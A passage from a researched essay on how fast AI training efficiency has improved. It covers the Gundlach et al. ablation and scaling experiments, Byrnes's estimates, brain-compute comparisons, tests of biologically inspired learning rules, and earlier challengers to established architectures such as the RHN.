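The fullest set of such experiments is in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Hans Gundlach and colleagues released in November 2025 and presented at the ICML conference in 2026. They tried to explain a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, the total that the eight-month halving time implies. They conclude that small models gained less than 100-fold, and that most of the remaining gain came from two changes whose benefits grow with training compute.

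### Removing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, experiments that replace one component of a model with an alternative and then retrain the model. Their test model had 3.6 million parameters, about 3% as many as the smallest version of GPT-2. For every variant, they retuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training. Then they measured the compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

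| Change | Reduction in training compute |
|---|---|
| Activation function (what each artificial neuron does to its input): GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17-fold |
| Position encoding (information about word order): sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44-fold |
| Normalisation (rescaling the numbers inside the network): after each processing step to before it | 1.87-fold |
| Optimiser (the rule that turns errors into adjustments): SGD to AdamW | 1.67-fold |
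| Learning-rate schedule (how the learning rate changes during training) | under 1.05-fold |

The team also built a "Retro Transformer", a modern Transformer with four components reverted to roughly their 2017 form. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version should have needed 3.55 times less compute. It needed only 1.33 times less, or 2.7 times less when comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves. The researchers explain the shortfall by comparing it to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might perform worse there than it did in a Model T, so swapping only the engine would overstate how much engines have improved.

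The mismatch between components also affects spillover. The Adam optimiser made Transformers more efficient, but most of the best networks of the previous generation used other optimisers. Likewise, a component taken from a Transformer may improve a brain-like method less than it improved the Transformer.

### How LSTMs and Transformers scale

Before the Transformer, most language models were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a text one word at a time and keep a running summary of it. To compare the two designs, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 11.2 million (up to 20.5 million in a later revision of the paper). They took the LSTM's settings mainly from a strong 2017 design, then removed dropout, a feature that made the LSTM worse on large amounts of web text. They gave both designs the same amount of learning-rate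 tuning.

They kept the runs that reached the lowest loss for their compute, from 10^16 FLOP upwards, and subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid. To the remainder they fitted a power law for each family:

**loss − 1.9 = a × C^(−b)**

C is training compute, a sets the height of the curve, and b sets how steeply loss falls as compute grows. Setting the two families' losses equal gives the Transformer's compute multiplier, where C is now the compute that the LSTM uses:

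**multiplier = k × C^(1 − b_LSTM / b_Transformer)**

If the two exponents are the same, the power of C is zero and the multiplier is a constant, k. If the LSTM's exponent is smaller, the multiplier grows with compute.

The LSTM's exponent was clearly smaller than the Transformer's. To reach a loss of 5.3, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, and to reach 4.4 it needed 29 times less. The modern and Retro Transformers had almost the same exponent, and switching between the Adam and SGD optimisers changed the exponent little. The tweaks since 2017 therefore seem to give roughly the same small gain at every scale.

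The fitted curves give the Transformer an advantage of about 77-fold at the scale of 2017's notable models. Ho's 2024 study estimated 60-fold for the same transition, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), by Jack Sanderson and colleagues, estimated 20- to 50-fold at around 10^19 FLOP, according to Gundlach and colleagues. The extrapolated figure is a little higher than both earlier estimates, so the fitted curves may overstate the gap even at this scale. Sanderson's team had already proposed that the gains from major transitions such as this one depend on compute, whereas components such as rotary encoding and layer normalisation bring modest gains of about 1.7-fold. The new experiments tested that proposal directly.

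Earlier studies had conflicting results on whether a design can change the exponent. A 2021 study of speech models found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs, while studies from 2017 and 2022 found that the exponent hardly changed from one design to another.

### Reaching 6,930-fold

The other scale-dependent change was the "Chinchilla" correction of 2022. DeepMind researchers showed that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion as compute grows. A 2020 study led by Jared Kaplan had advised putting most of the extra compute into larger models. The two recipes perform about equally well near the scale Kaplan tested, but their performance diverges in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this effect from published equations rather than by training new models.

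They then extended their curves to the training compute of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. In the first version of the paper, the switch from LSTMs to Kaplan-style Transformers gives a 725-fold gain at that scale, and the Chinchilla correction gives a further 3.7-fold gain. The improvements that work equally well at every scale contribute only a factor of 2.6. That factor includes a twofold allowance, taken from other papers, for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word. The product of the three factors matches the 6,930-fold gain in the ICML abstract, allowing for rounding.

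The two scale-dependent factors multiply to about 2,700. Because the gains multiply, the researchers calculate shares using logarithms, which gives these two factors 89% of the total gain of 6,930. The researchers suggest that the remaining factor of 3.2 between this total and 22,000 might come from data selection, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or many small innovations they did not test.

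A later revision of the paper lowers the total gain to 3,360-fold, with a scale-dependent share of 88%. The entire change comes from the LSTM comparison, where the gain falls from 725-fold to 352-fold. The total also depends on which year's compute is used. At the compute of notable models in 2025, about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, the total in the first version was 21,400-fold, and MIT FutureTech, the group's laboratory, attributes 91% of that to the two scale-dependent changes. Across these calculations, the total varies by a factor of six, but the share changes little.

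### How one switch looks like steady progress

Suppose developers switch to a new design that is 10 times more efficient than the old one at the training scale then in use. They never improve the design again, but they quadruple their training compute every year, and its advantage over the old design grows 1.6-fold with each quadrupling.

| Years after the switch | Training compute | Gain over the old design | Gain over the old design at the original scale | Gain over the new design as first used |
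|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 26 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 41 | 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 256 | 66 | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 105 | 10 | 1 |

An analyst who compares each year's largest model with the old design sees efficiency rise by 60% a year, even though nobody has invented anything since the switch. A small laboratory that stays at the original scale sees no further gain, and neither does an analyst who uses the new design as the baseline.

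In an example close to their paper's own extrapolation, Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever-larger Transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

It is less certain whether the same illusion affected Ho's 2024 estimate. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* pointed out that its data include many models of different sizes and dates after 2018. If newer models were no better than older ones with the same compute, the statistics should in principle have shown no progress. But the commenter conceded that date and compute are so closely correlated in the data that the results are very noisy. Ho accepts that his method left out scale dependence, and considers it a plausible reason why so many studies find fast progress.

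### How far the target has moved

Researchers who start by testing a brain-like method in small experiments will compare it with small language models, which have improved far more slowly than the headline rates. In the first version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the 6.3-fold gain they had measured at about 10^15 FLOP by published estimates of the gains from mixture-of-experts, better data and better tokenisers. This gave a 60-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, or about 45% a year, much of it from replacing the LSTM.

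Forethought makes a similar comparison at a larger scale. Along the path that notable models actually took, the paper's 21,400-fold gain means that efficiency doubled about every seven months. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the gain would have been 155-fold, with a doubling time of about 13 months. (The paper's own text gives only about 20-fold at that scale.)

Nearly all of these gains came from the switch to the Transformer, a one-time change that a new competing method won't encounter again. The tested refinements since then add up to a 1.33-fold gain, or 2.7-fold with the mixture-of-experts allowance. The 2.7-fold gain works out to about 18% a year from 2017 to 2023. At that rate a thousandfold lead would last about 42 years, compared with 6.3 years if language models improved threefold a year. The threefold rate is so much higher because it includes a change of design, while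 the 18% includes only refinements to the Transformer.

The same reasoning applies to large models if the challenger's lead is measured against today's Transformers. Training a larger Transformer with today's methods does not make those methods more efficient, so the incumbent's g can only come from new discoveries. The experiments found few large discoveries between 2017 and 2023 apart from the Chinchilla correction.

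But a low average since 2017 is little evidence against another change as large as the Transformer. Forethought suggests that each increase in compute lets researchers find improvements that had no visible benefit at smaller scales. If so, past rates are a weak guide to future ones, and progress could be slower or much faster.

### Objections to the experiments

Ho thinks the results lend considerable support to scale dependence but are not a "slam-dunk". The first version used training runs of 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP, and less than 10^17 for the LSTMs, to infer gains at up to 10^23. He calls this "heroically extrapolating" over five orders of magnitude. The advantage might grow at a different rate at larger scales. Ho says the runs were so small because the team had little compute.

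The field has already made one large mistake of this kind. Kaplan's recipe was wrong partly because it was based on small models, and the Chinchilla correction came only after developers had trained much larger ones. Byrnes suggests that the correction took until 2022 because the mistake made little difference in small training runs and exposing it required a series of very expensive ones. The LSTM–Transformer comparison could contain a similar error, which could either overstate or understate the Transformer's advantage.

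Gundlach and colleagues also had far less published work to draw on for the LSTM than for the Transformer. They acknowledge that the LSTM might scale better with better settings at every size, and that the field took many years to find the best way to scale Transformers. A brain-like method would have the same disadvantage in a comparison, and its inventors might underestimate how steeply it improves with compute.

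Another objection is that the team tested too few innovations. A commenter on Byrnes's post counted six, against more than 40 in the field. The list, drafted largely by an AI model, draws on the published methods of the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. It includes the Muon optimiser, which the commenter credits with about a twofold gain on its own, and a memory-saving form of attention, the step in which a Transformer relates each word to the others.

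A co-author replied that the team knew of these methods and considered them important. But the team was trying to account for Ho's 2024 estimate, and both papers cover only innovations from 2012 to the first half of 2023, so the team's low figures can't be used as the rate of progress for 2024 or later.

The mixture-of-experts allowance may be too low even for the period in question. Forethought cites two studies in which the advantage of these designs grows with compute. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20. These estimates are hard to reconcile, since the gain should be larger at 10^22. But if either is roughly right, Transformers themselves have had a scale-dependent improvement, and g for large models is higher than the experiments suggest.

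### Byrnes's tally since 2018

Byrnes used the paper to estimate how much the core learning algorithm has improved since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. He allows threefold for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5-fold for the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues studied, and twofold for tricks they did not study. These multiply to about ninefold, so he puts the total at probably less than tenfold, or about 30% a year.

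He leaves several kinds of progress out of that figure. Methods that let models handle long texts seem very important to him, but he doesn't know how to quantify them. He counts better data, faster code and reinforcement learning separately.

The estimate is informal. Byrnes has never trained a language model, and the first version of his post put the gain at only 3- to 5-fold. He doubled it after commenters listed improvements he had missed. If Muon alone is worth twofold, it accounts for all the gain he allowed for untested tricks. But the ablations show that improvements usually yield less together than their separate gains would suggest, so a list of 40 improvements doesn't imply a very large total.

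Forethought's figures for mixture-of-experts are a more serious problem for Byrnes's estimate. Replacing his threefold gain with sevenfold raises his total to 21-fold, or 46% a year over eight years, and replacing it with 20-fold raises the total to 60-fold, or 67% a year.

A commenter also objected to the exclusion of reinforcement learning. If it lets a small model match a larger one trained only to predict text, it reduces the compute needed for that level of performance, which is how Byrnes defines efficiency. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho lists an estimate that early reasoning models gained roughly 10-fold on science and mathematics benchmarks. Multiplying that by Byrnes's 10-fold gives 100-fold in eight years, or 78% a year, not counting the extra compute that reasoning models use to answer.

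Byrnes replied that he was only asking whether reinforcement learning could explain the published rates for text prediction, not playing down its importance. His 30% is therefore a reasonable g for a challenger that competes with the Transformer as a learning algorithm, but it is too low for one that competes with everything developers now do to a model.

### Two repeated-training contests

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that has run since May 2024, measures progress by how quickly contestants can train a model of fixed size to a fixed loss. The model is the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and all contestants train on the same collection of text.

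A commenter on Byrnes's post shared a statistical analysis of the records, summarized by Google's Gemini model. Up to about the twelfth record, training time was proportional to the number of records raised to the power −0.80. After that the exponent was −0.53. On the first trend, doubling the number of records cuts the time by 43%, which makes the twelfth record about seven times faster than the first. On the second, a doubling cuts it by only 31%, and it would take the next twelve records together to achieve that. The records came at very uneven intervals, so neither trend can be converted into a yearly rate.

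According to the summary, contestants made the easy gains early, including the Muon optimiser, and the break in the trend coincided with a faster way of computing attention. Later contestants competed over seconds. Because the contest measures time, it also rewards improvements that don't reduce the number of operations. Byrnes notes that one contestant gained 9% in 2024 just by updating PyTorch, the software library that runs the training.

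The speedrun is evidence that small language models are still improving. Contestants found large savings at a small scale in a short time, some from methods too recent for Gundlach and colleagues to test. But it also shows that such savings quickly become harder to find when the task stays the same.

Karpathy's nanochat, the $73 model that matches GPT-2, allows a comparison over a longer period. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, while nanochat trains in three hours on a single machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. The comparison uses CORE, a set of tests, rather than the loss on a fixed text.

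The table converts Byrnes's rough division of the 600-fold fall in cost into yearly rates.

| Source of the saving | Factor over seven years | Average yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 29% |
| Better learning algorithm | 5 | 26% |
| Optimisation for the particular set-up | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 35% |

Only the hardware figure comes from a measured trend, Epoch AI's estimate that performance per dollar rises 30% a year. Byrnes chose the other three figures to be plausible and to multiply to the right total, and he says he did not check them closely. He wanted to test whether his account could fit the nanochat result, and it can. Other divisions, such as 10-fold from the algorithm and 4-fold from data, would fit equally well.

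If the division is roughly right, very little of the 600-fold fall would reduce a challenger's lead, since cheaper chips help both sides. A thousandfold lead would last about 30 years against the fivefold gain in the learning algorithm alone. Adding the optimisation gain shortens this to 19 years, and adding better data shortens it to between 10 and 11.

### The role of better data

Better data may be the largest source of improvement in the nanochat comparison. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat learns from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational text selected with far more effort. Because the CORE tests measure reasoning and knowledge, Byrnes would be "shocked" if the change of data had not made a major difference.

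The most prominent argument that data explains most progress comes from the researcher Beren Millidge, and Ho summarises it. Developers have moved from uncurated web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. They have also spent a lot on data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion, and Ho adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data-related costs. Ho finds synthetic data, including the outputs of larger models, the strongest part of the case.

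Data also explains why, as Ho observes, capabilities improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute. Scale dependence can't explain this, because progress should have slowed if scale-dependent changes had been its main source.

But Ho doubts that the numbers add up. Some studies try to exclude models that learned from synthetic data or from larger models, and still find very fast progress. Direct comparisons of datasets also give mixed results. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large study whose researchers claim a tenfold efficiency gain for their own dataset. In the same study, most common web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. Gundlach and colleagues could not run such a comparison themselves, because loss depends on the text used to measure it.

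Gains from data are hard to separate from gains from algorithms, as an argument over DeepMind's Gopher model shows. A commenter on Byrnes's post noted that Gopher, from 2021, used about a tenth of the compute of two families of models from 2023 to reach the same score on a common-sense benchmark. None of the models had used distillation or data aimed at the benchmark, and Gopher's published description gave no obvious algorithmic reason for the difference. The commenter took this as evidence of large gains that Byrnes's tally misses. Byrnes replied that DeepMind had trained Gopher on about 20 times more text from books, and that an older model beating newer ones was odd evidence for progress over time. He granted that undisclosed methods or better settings could also explain the result.

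A challenger that learns from text could use the same improved datasets, at least those that are public. The brain-like method that Byrnes expects would gain almost nothing from them. Language models, meanwhile, would keep improving on any test for which developers can buy or generate suitable examples. The brain-like method's lead would then last longer on unfamiliar tasks, for which nobody has yet prepared data.

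## How large a lead brain-like methods have, estimated and measured

No brain-like method yet rivals a language model, so researchers can't measure the initial lead, L, directly. They estimate it from the brain instead, and their guesses range from no lead to a lead of many thousandfold. They have also built and tested smaller systems that copy some feature of the brain. In these experiments, brain-inspired learning rules have at best matched ordinary training.

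### A lifetime of compute

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated the brain's speed for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. The method he trusts most counts spikes, the short electrical pulses that neurons send each other through connections called synapses. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each passes on 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to do the work of each spike at a synapse, matching the brain takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

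Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough for a computer to match the human brain's performance on tasks, and he puts the chance that it would need more than 10^21 at under 10%. He calls these back-of-the-envelope calculations and warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

If a person's brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, it performs about 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP in the first 20 years of life (about 6.3 × 10^8 seconds). Greenblatt uses a rough figure of 3 × 10^23. GPT-4's training run used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 32 times the first figure and 67 times Greenblatt's.

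| Brain's speed (FLOP per second) | Compute over 20 years (FLOP) | GPT-4's training compute divided by this | The same for a hypothetical run of 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 6.3 × 10^21 | 3,200 | 160,000 |
| 10^14 | 6.3 × 10^22 | 320 | 16,000 |
| 10^15 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 32 | 1,600 |
| 10^16 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.2 | 160 |
| 10^17 | 6.3 × 10^25 | 0.3 | 16 |

A tenfold change in the brain estimate moves the GPT-4 ratio from 32 to 320 or about 3. If language models improve threefold a year, tools are mature and there is no spillover, a lead of 320 would last a little over five years, a lead of 32 about three years, and a lead of 3 about one year. GPT-4 dates from 2022 and 2023, so several of those years have already passed.

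The last column shows how much the ratio depends on the training run in the numerator. The ratio there is 50 times higher than in the GPT-4 column because the developer spent more, with no change to either learning algorithm. Dividing the largest known training run by a human lifetime is therefore a poor measure of efficiency unless the extra spending gave the model abilities that people also have.

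### The low end of the range

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, starts from Carlsmith's calculation and lowers the estimate at each step. He prefers a figure of 10^14 synapses to 10^15, which he traces partly to an unexplained number in a talk and partly to a calculation that assumed all neurons have as many connections as the large ones in the cortex. He also thinks that 0.1 spikes a second is a better estimate than 1, and that one operation per event is enough, because on one theory a neuron's branches do little more than combine signals with ANDs and ORs. These changes bring the estimate to 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP per second.

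He then argues that even this is too high, because it is the computation needed to imitate neurons, and a programmer who understood the brain's algorithm could write it directly for a chip. He compares this to running old video games on a PC. One programmer needed a 3-gigahertz PC to imitate a 3-megahertz Super Nintendo perfectly, but in the 1990s less exact imitations ran the same games on 25-megahertz PCs. Byrnes would divide the estimate by perhaps 100 for this reason, though he says he isn't justifying the number. Dividing his range by 100 would raise the GPT-4 ratio to between 32,000 and 320,000. He doesn't adopt that reduced range, and treats 10^14 FLOP per second as a very conservative upper bound.

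In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts 1,000 times less training compute than the language models of 2022 used, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Spread over 20 years, that is about 3 × 10^13 FLOP per second, in the middle of his range. It also roughly fits his expectation that researchers would train such a system in a couple of weeks on about ten H100 chips. At 10^15 low-precision operations per second each, ten fully used chips perform 1.2 × 10^22 operations in two weeks. No training run keeps its chips fully busy, so the actual total would fall further below 2 × 10^22.

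Byrnes gave a 75% probability that a high-end gaming PC of January 2023 could run a human-level system at human speed, about three years after the method became widely known. If he was wrong by a factor of a thousand or more, he thought the most likely reason was that researchers would miss some principle the brain uses to save computation and use brute force instead. The median estimate from 108 forecasters on a Metaculus question was 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second for human-level AI, though the question set a much lower bar than Byrnes, who required the ability to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. Running at that speed for twenty years would take 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly ten times GPT-4's training compute, so the brain-like method would start at a disadvantage.

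Memory may be a tighter limit than arithmetic. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information, which would fit on a gaming card with 16 gigabytes of memory. He later raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. Another researcher, Jacob Cannell, told him that training would take around 1,000 chips because of memory, not arithmetic. Carlsmith makes a similar point about brain simulations. One neuroscientist would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all his simulated synapses. He could not store that much, so he had to rebuild the wiring at every time step. A brain-like method limited by memory would have low hardware utilisation.

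### When the ratio is a lead

L compares the compute that two methods need to reach the same performance, but a 20-year-old and GPT-4 are good at different things. GPT-4 knows far more facts than any person. A person can start a company and run it for years, which Byrnes thinks language models still cannot do without human intervention. If no amount of compute would let a language model do that, a ratio of 32 greatly understates the brain's advantage at it.

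The ratio overstates the brain's lead on tasks that language models already do well. The compute needed to roughly match GPT-4's benchmark score fell about 150-fold between March 2023 and July 2025, according to Scher's trend line. That brings GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP down to about 1.3 × 10^23, a fifth of the central estimate for the compute used in a human upbringing. If the brain runs at 10^14 FLOP per second, its lead on these tasks would be only about twofold.

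Byrnes has also roughly compared the compute needed to run the brain and GPT-3, and he finds that the brain needs more. He supposes that a tenth of the cortex does the kind of verbal thinking that GPT-3 does, and that one thought takes about 0.3 seconds. At 10^14 FLOP per second, a thought then takes 3 × 10^12 operations. One forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes about 3 × 10^11, a tenth as many. If the comparison is fair, the brain's efficiency must come from how little training it needs.

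The brain's training is short by the standards of machine learning. Raising a person for 20 years takes about 20 times the compute of one year of adult work. Byrnes cites Holden Karnofsky's estimate that the same ratio for AI systems might be several hundred million. He has no good explanation for the gap and mostly attributes it to different algorithms. If a brain-like system needed as much training relative to a year of running as a language model does, one that ran at 10^15 FLOP per second would take around 10^31 FLOP to train, half a million times as much as GPT-4. The claim of a large lead therefore depends on copying the way the brain learns, and not just its size and speed.

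One proposed explanation is that evolution did much of the training in advance. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that hundreds of millions of years of selection produced human drives such as curiosity, and that developers would have to use some compute to find a substitute. Byrnes agrees that evolution built in some fine-tuned design, but thinks a small team could recover it by trial and error. If he is right, developers only have to do the search once, as part of research, and it doesn't affect L. If every new system has to relearn what evolution supplied, every training run needs that extra compute and a 20-year total is far too low.

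The brain also shows only that some algorithm can learn with this little compute, and researchers may not find it. Carlsmith estimates that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough given the right software, "which may be very hard to create". Money is no longer the obstacle, since Greenblatt put the cost of 3 × 10^23 FLOP at about $200,000 and expected it to fall to about $30,000 within five years.

An early version of the algorithm might also be much less efficient than the brain. In a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt suggests that developers might start with a system that needs 1,000 times a human lifetime's compute to match top experts, and improve it gradually. With the central lifetime figure, that first system would need 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP, about 32 times as much as GPT-4. The brain-like method would then start well behind language models, and its whole lead would have to come from later discoveries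 about the method, which are h in the formula.

### Learning rules that try to replace backpropagation

Most measured comparisons concern the learning rule, the procedure for adjusting each connection. Neural networks normally use backpropagation, which works backwards from an error, layer by layer, to calculate how much each connection contributed to it. Neuroscientists doubt that the brain can do this, because the error signal would have to travel back through connections exactly as strong as the forward ones without changing the neurons' activity. Researchers have therefore looked for local rules, which adjust a connection using only information from nearby neurons.

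In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018), Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues tested two families of alternatives, feedback alignment and target propagation. Feedback alignment sends errors back through fixed random connections, so they don't have to match the strengths of the forward connections. Target propagation trains a second set of connections to run each layer approximately in reverse, and uses them to work out what activity each layer should have produced.

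On MNIST, which has small images of handwritten digits, many of these methods came close to backpropagation. On CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten categories, one version of target propagation roughly matched backpropagation in a simple network but fell behind in a network whose units each receive input from only a small part of the image, like those in the visual system. The team then tested the methods on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 categories.

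| Method | ImageNet error rate (first guess) |
|---|---|
| Target propagation, best version | 98.3% |
| Feedback alignment | 93.1% |
| Backpropagation, similar network | 71.4% |
| Backpropagation, standard image-recognition design | 63.9% |

Random guessing would be wrong 99.9% of the time, so target propagation had learned almost nothing. Backpropagation did better even though the set-up favoured the other methods. Bartunov and colleagues searched by hand for network designs that suited target propagation, then used the same designs for the other methods and tuned each method's settings separately. They also left out weight sharing, a standard technique in image recognition that the brain probably cannot use.

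The biological methods were also at a disadvantage because researchers had spent years finding good designs and settings for networks that use backpropagation. The team thought similar work might still rescue target propagation. One relative of feedback alignment could not run on ImageNet because its extra connections did not fit in a chip's 16 gigabytes of memory. *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* (2018) appeared later the same year, so it remained unsettled whether such methods could scale.

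The 2018 experiments compared final accuracy, not compute, so they give no value for L. But they tested the methods at several levels of difficulty. The brain-like methods were only slightly behind on the digits, and fell further behind as the tasks got harder.

### Predictive coding in very deep networks

In predictive coding, a theory of the brain that researchers have turned into a training method, each layer of a network tries to predict the activity of the next. The network as a whole tries to reduce an "energy", which is the sum of its squared prediction errors:

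**F = ½ × Σ ‖ z_ℓ − p_ℓ(z_(ℓ−1)) ‖²**

Here z_ℓ is the activity of layer ℓ, and p_ℓ is the prediction of that activity from the layer before. For each example, the program first holds the connections fixed and adjusts the activities, step by step, until F stops falling. Then it adjusts the connections to reduce F further. Both stages use only information from neighbouring layers.

The first stage takes a lot of computation because it repeats many times for each example, while backpropagation makes one pass forwards and one back. Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) show in *μPC* that this stage gets harder as networks get wider, and especially as they get deeper. The energy landscape turns into something like a long, narrow valley, so the program needs more and more small steps to reach the bottom. Signals can also fade or blow up as they pass through many layers.

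Innocenti and colleagues stopped the signals from fading or blowing up by rescaling them according to the network's width and depth. This let them train networks of up to 128 layers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two simple image datasets. They believe nobody had trained such deep networks with a local rule before. They also found that learning rates chosen for a small network worked in a wider or deeper one, so a developer could tune a 16-layer network and use the same settings at 128 layers. That would remove part of a new method's tooling deficit with little effort.

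Researchers in mainstream deep learning devised the rescaling for networks that use backpropagation. It also solved a problem that had held predictive coding back, which is an example of spillover from the incumbent method.

The baseline was fair, because the networks trained with backpropagation used the same rescaling. But *μPC* claims competitive accuracy, not fewer operations. The team tested many depths and widths, but only on easy classification tasks, and the 2018 results show that success on digits can fail to carry over to harder images. The narrow-valley problem also remains, and gets worse with depth under the new scaling. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025), Innocenti's longer treatment of the subject, calls the result "a first step" towards more complex designs.

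There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that this kind of predictive coding would use less compute. Innocenti and colleagues prove that, for a simplified type of network under certain conditions, the energy that predictive coding minimizes becomes the ordinary squared error, and the method computes the same adjustment as backpropagation. Where that holds, predictive coding takes many steps to compute what backpropagation gets in two passes, so it would need more operations on the same chips.

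The balance might be different on other hardware. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* points out that local rules suit biological tissue, which is noisy and has no good way to coordinate distant parts, but graphics chips don't have those limits. A chip that worked more like tissue might run a local rule on less energy, even if the rule needed more operations than backpropagation. That would give the owners of such chips a lead in energy use.

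### Systems that learn from less experience

Byrnes expects a brain-like system to learn a model of the world and plan with it. Some existing systems do this in games, and their measured advantage is that they need less data. People also learn from fewer examples than language models do, but learning from fewer examples does not necessarily take less compute, as these systems show.

EfficientZero V2 (Wang et al., 2024) learns to predict what will happen in an Atari game and searches through possible moves before acting. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* reports that after about two hours of play, its median score was 1.29 times the human baseline and its mean was 2.43 times. It did badly on some games that require long exploration before the first reward. Dreamer 4, from 2025, learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without playing the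 game itself during training. It beat earlier systems that used 100 times more data.

Both systems need less real experience because they also practise on imagined experience, which takes computation. EfficientZero V2 also goes back over old games with its improved model to learn more from them. AlphaZero played 40 million games against itself. Byrnes, replying to the post, says he would still regard 40 million as the important number even if all but 100 of those games could have taken place inside a learned model of the rules. That is also the important number for a developer, who has to pay for the chips that run the imagined games.

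These systems are closer to Byrnes's idea than predictive coding is, but they are also ordinary deep learning, and Dreamer 4 uses a Transformer. If planning with a learned model proves valuable outside games, language-model developers can adopt it, and it will then count as progress in language models.

Language-model developers have other ways to help models learn more from less text. In a 2026 experiment that the post describes, Lee and colleagues first trained a model on about 160 million tokens of artificial patterns generated by simple rules on a grid, and then on normal text, mathematics or code. The model learned 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than one without this initial training, and starting with the patterns worked better than starting with ten times as much ordinary web text. This saved both data and compute. In another method, a model writes new variations on its own training documents.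 With models of 3 and 6 billion parameters, this method recovered up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times more original text would have brought, but generating the variations took extra compute.

The post concludes that most of the remaining ways to train on less data will take more computation, and that a training run for human-level AI is probably at least a thousand times beyond what the best consumer chip can do. Byrnes disagrees, and still thinks the brain learns much more from the same data than current methods do. But he says he expects training to need little computation mainly because of his estimate of how much computation the brain performs, so the case for a thousandfold lead still depends mostly on the count of synapses and spikes.

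## What happened to earlier challengers

Researchers have retested several new machine learning methods whose inventors claimed a lead over established ones. Most of these leads shrank or vanished once somebody tuned the older method as carefully as the new one. The clearest exception is the Transformer, which replaced earlier networks within about three years.

### Recurrent networks with better settings

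In 2016, two newer recurrent designs seemed to have overtaken the LSTM. The recurrent highway network (RHN) puts each word through several processing steps in a row. The other design, NAS, came out of an automated search through thousands of candidates. On the Penn Treebank, the RHN reached a perplexity of 65.4 and NAS reached 64.0, against 69.0 for the best published LSTM of similar size. (Lower perplexity means better prediction.)

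These results came from different teams, with different code and different amounts of tuning. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) treated all three designs the same way, using an automated tuner to choose six or seven settings for each network. These included the learning rate and several forms of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to keep it from simply memorising the text. One of the LSTMs took about 1,500 trials to tune.

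| Design (24 to 28 million parameters) | Best earlier perplexity | Perplexity after equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

In about a year, the RHN went from 3.6 points ahead of the LSTM to 3.9 points behind. Even an LSTM with 10 million parameters did better than an RHN with 24 million. The LSTM's lead was larger on a second collection of text. On a third, the designs performed almost equally, but there the team trained for only about a tenth as long as the RHN's inventors had.

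The LSTM gained about three times as much from the tuning as the RHN did. Melis and colleagues think the RHN's inventors had probably tuned it more thoroughly already, since people who develop a new design almost inevitably tune it as they work. Those developers then compare the new design with an older baseline whose settings nobody has revisited. The factor u in the formula for the surviving lead treats the challenger as the less mature method, but in small published experiments the incumbent often has the worse settings.

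### Image recognition after the Vision Transformer

For most of the 2010s, the best image-recognition systems were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from 2015, became the usual baseline. The Vision Transformer, introduced in 2020, cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. DeiT-S, a version with about as many parameters as ResNet-50, classified 79.8% of the ImageNet test pictures correctly, compared with the usual figure of 76.1% for ResNet-50.

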